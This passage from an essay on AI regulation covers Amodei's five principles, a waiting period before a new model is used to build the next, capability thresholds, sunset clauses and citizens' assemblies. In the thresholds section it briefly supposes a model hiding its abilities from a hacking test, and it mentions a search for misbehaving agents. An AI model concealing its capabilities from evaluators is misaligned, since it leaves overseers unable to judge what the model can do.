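1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test it, and regulators can block its release, internal use or training.
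3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. A company may not train or deploy a model beyond certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The second principle closes the gap in the June proposal by letting a regulator stop a dangerous model inside the company. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He still rejects a pause, saying that authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely.

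The newest idea is a waiting period during which a company's researchers could not use a new model to make future models more capable. Amodei compares it to the control rod that slows a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

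Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested a waiting period in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the company's previous AI model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse.

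If a rival six months behind ignored the rule and kept its own pace, a delay of 126 days would leave an American lead of slightly under two months, while a delay of 37 days would leave almost five. Both delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. An American law could not impose a delay that long without giving up the lead to such a rival, unless the rival also slowed down. His targets therefore depend heavily on the agreement with China, which is the part of his plan furthest from happening.

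Critics who take Amodei's description of the danger seriously think his remedy is too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that the tests and audits would have consequences. A company could write one risk report to comply with the law and use another for its real decisions, which he says Anthropic has already done in California.

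Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Besides the permanent ban on superintelligence, their bill would pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. A slow Congress would then delay the companies rather than leave them free to continue. If Congress took 39 months, as the EU did over the AI Act, a rival that started six months behind and kept going would be 33 months ahead when the pause ended.

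Others doubt that Anthropic wants the law its chief executive describes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but points out that the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill. That bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when the model threatened imminent catastrophe. He suggests that someone draft the law in the essay and ask Anthropic whether it supports it.

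Anthropic also answers to new shareholders. It went public 11 days before the essay appeared, and its valuation was $2 trillion on the first day before settling at about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The essay announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic had already disclosed, in its October share prospectus, a delay of more than a month, and that no outsider can check either the old date or the new one. The shares rose on the day the essay appeared, though purchases by index funds may explain part of the rise.

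The voluntary steps do set Anthropic back. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's reply that six weeks is a substantial delay because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. A law would put it at less of a disadvantage than acting alone, because its American competitors would have to wait too. That gives the company a selfish reason to want the law, but it is also the usual reason for having one.

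### Thresholds that trigger a response

American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020, and no official had to decide at the time to halt trading. Amodei's fifth principle would work similarly, but a company would have to stop training for much longer than 15 minutes, so a false alarm would do more harm.

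The difficulty is finding something to measure. Compute is easy to count, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, but a small distilled model may be more capable than its compute suggests. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A score of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, and a better model scores lower. A law could require a company to pause when its model's score on an agreed set of texts fell below a certain level, until evaluators confirmed that its safeguards had kept up.

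Perplexity tracks general ability, so it wouldn't reveal that a model had become good at attacking power grids. A hacking test would be more direct, provided that someone had thought of the danger in time to write one and that the model didn't hide its abilities. Congress could set thresholds for known dangers and reserve a regulator's emergency power for the rest.

Companies already set their own thresholds, but they can also remove them. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In the power-grid example, OpenAI could use this exception as soon as the Chinese model came out. It could reasonably argue that holding its model back would no longer keep the ability away from attackers. But a second dangerous model could still add to the harm if the grid operators hadn't finished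 their repairs.

### Narrow rules and expiry dates

Lawmakers can also write a general duty into a statute and let an agency fill in the details and update them as the technology changes. China's regulators work in a similar way but have fewer courts and legislators to satisfy. An ordinary American regulation often takes more than a year because the agency has to publish a draft, consider comments and defend its reasoning in court. In some fields, the agency can issue the rule first and take comments later.

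The Commerce Department did this in October 2022, when it restricted chip exports to China through an interim rule that took full effect within two weeks. Nvidia soon designed chips that fell just below the limits, and the department closed the gap a year later. An interim rule would be quick enough to cover the power-grid model, but a correction that took a year would arrive six months after the Chinese model. Congress would also have to spell out what the agency may change, because since 2024 American courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

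Another danger of giving officials the power to act quickly is that they will keep it. President Carter declared a national emergency over the hostages in Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 45 years later. Congress can end such an emergency only by passing a measure that the president can veto, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency at the Mexican border.

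The June order that made Anthropic withdraw two models raised the same worry about AI. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the podcaster Shapira welcomed the order as proof that the government can stop a model, though he thought officials had handled it "like a clown show". His interviewer, Prakash Narayanan, saw the start of "a small tyranny". He argued that without a settled procedure, such orders look selective and almost vengeful, and the industry stops trusting the government.

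An expiry date, or sunset clause, makes a power end unless the legislature votes to keep it. Deadlock among Tsebelis's veto players in a divided Congress would normally keep a power in place, but with a sunset clause it lets the power lapse. Britain allowed most of the temporary powers in its Coronavirus Act to expire in March 2022, after two years. The American record is less encouraging. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an expiry date, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

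Expiry dates can apply to individual orders too. If an order against the power-grid model lasted 90 days, the government would have to explain halfway through the six months what the grid operators had repaired and why they needed longer. A second order would expire around the time the Chinese model appeared, when holding back the American one would achieve much less. Short expiry dates suit these orders better than they suit the regulator itself, which would struggle to hire good testers if its existence were in doubt every few months.

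### Asking the public

These designs all leave open how much risk people are willing to accept in return for faster medical progress, economic growth or a larger lead over China. Experts have no special claim to answer that question. One way to find out is to hold a citizens' assembly, in which organisers choose ordinary people by lot, give them evidence from experts on different sides, and ask them for recommendations.

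Citizens' assemblies are slow but cheap. In a 2020 review of almost 300 deliberative exercises, the OECD found that assemblies met for about 19 days on average, spread over 11 months. Citizens' juries, which are smaller, needed about four days over five weeks. Climate Assembly UK, which brought 108 people together for six weekends in 2020, cost £520,000. OpenAI spent almost that much in a single day searching its records for misbehaving agents.

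In the power-grid example, an 11-month assembly would report five months after the Chinese model came out. A jury could finish in time, although organisers also need weeks to recruit its members. An assembly would be more useful beforehand, when it could help decide how dangerous a model has to be before a regulator blocks it, or whether companies should publish the weights of their strongest models. Other stages often take longer than the assembly. Ireland's citizens' assembly spent five weekends on abortion and voted in April 2017, and the referendum was held 13 months later.

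Several governments and companies have tried this with AI. Belgium gathered 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends in 2024, while it chaired the EU's Council. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University asked 1,545 people in four countries how chatbots should behave. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, also invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a test model on the resulting principles. The model did as well as a comparable one on language and mathematics and showed less social bias.

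AI might also shorten the discussion itself. In experiments that Google DeepMind published in 2024, a language model read participants' opinions and drafted a statement for the group to endorse. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. That is a small advantage in quality, but a model can write a draft within minutes and work with hundreds of groups at once. A company that supplied the mediator for a debate about AI regulation would have a conflict of interest.

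The advice matters only if someone has to follow it. "Democracy Levels", a 2024 framework by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, ranks organisations by how much power over a decision they have given to a democratic process. At the lowest level, a company or government decides alone. A little higher, it consults the public but makes the final decision itself. At the upper levels, the public's decision is binding, and the public can also choose which questions to consider. The framework assesses the quality of the process separately, such as whether participants were representative and well informed, because a binding vote by a badly chosen group would be worse than good advice.

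Most of the AI exercises belong near the bottom of that scale. Anthropic later added one principle from its public experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models, but the company chose which one. In September Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate, but none of the five principles he published in November reserves a decision for the public.
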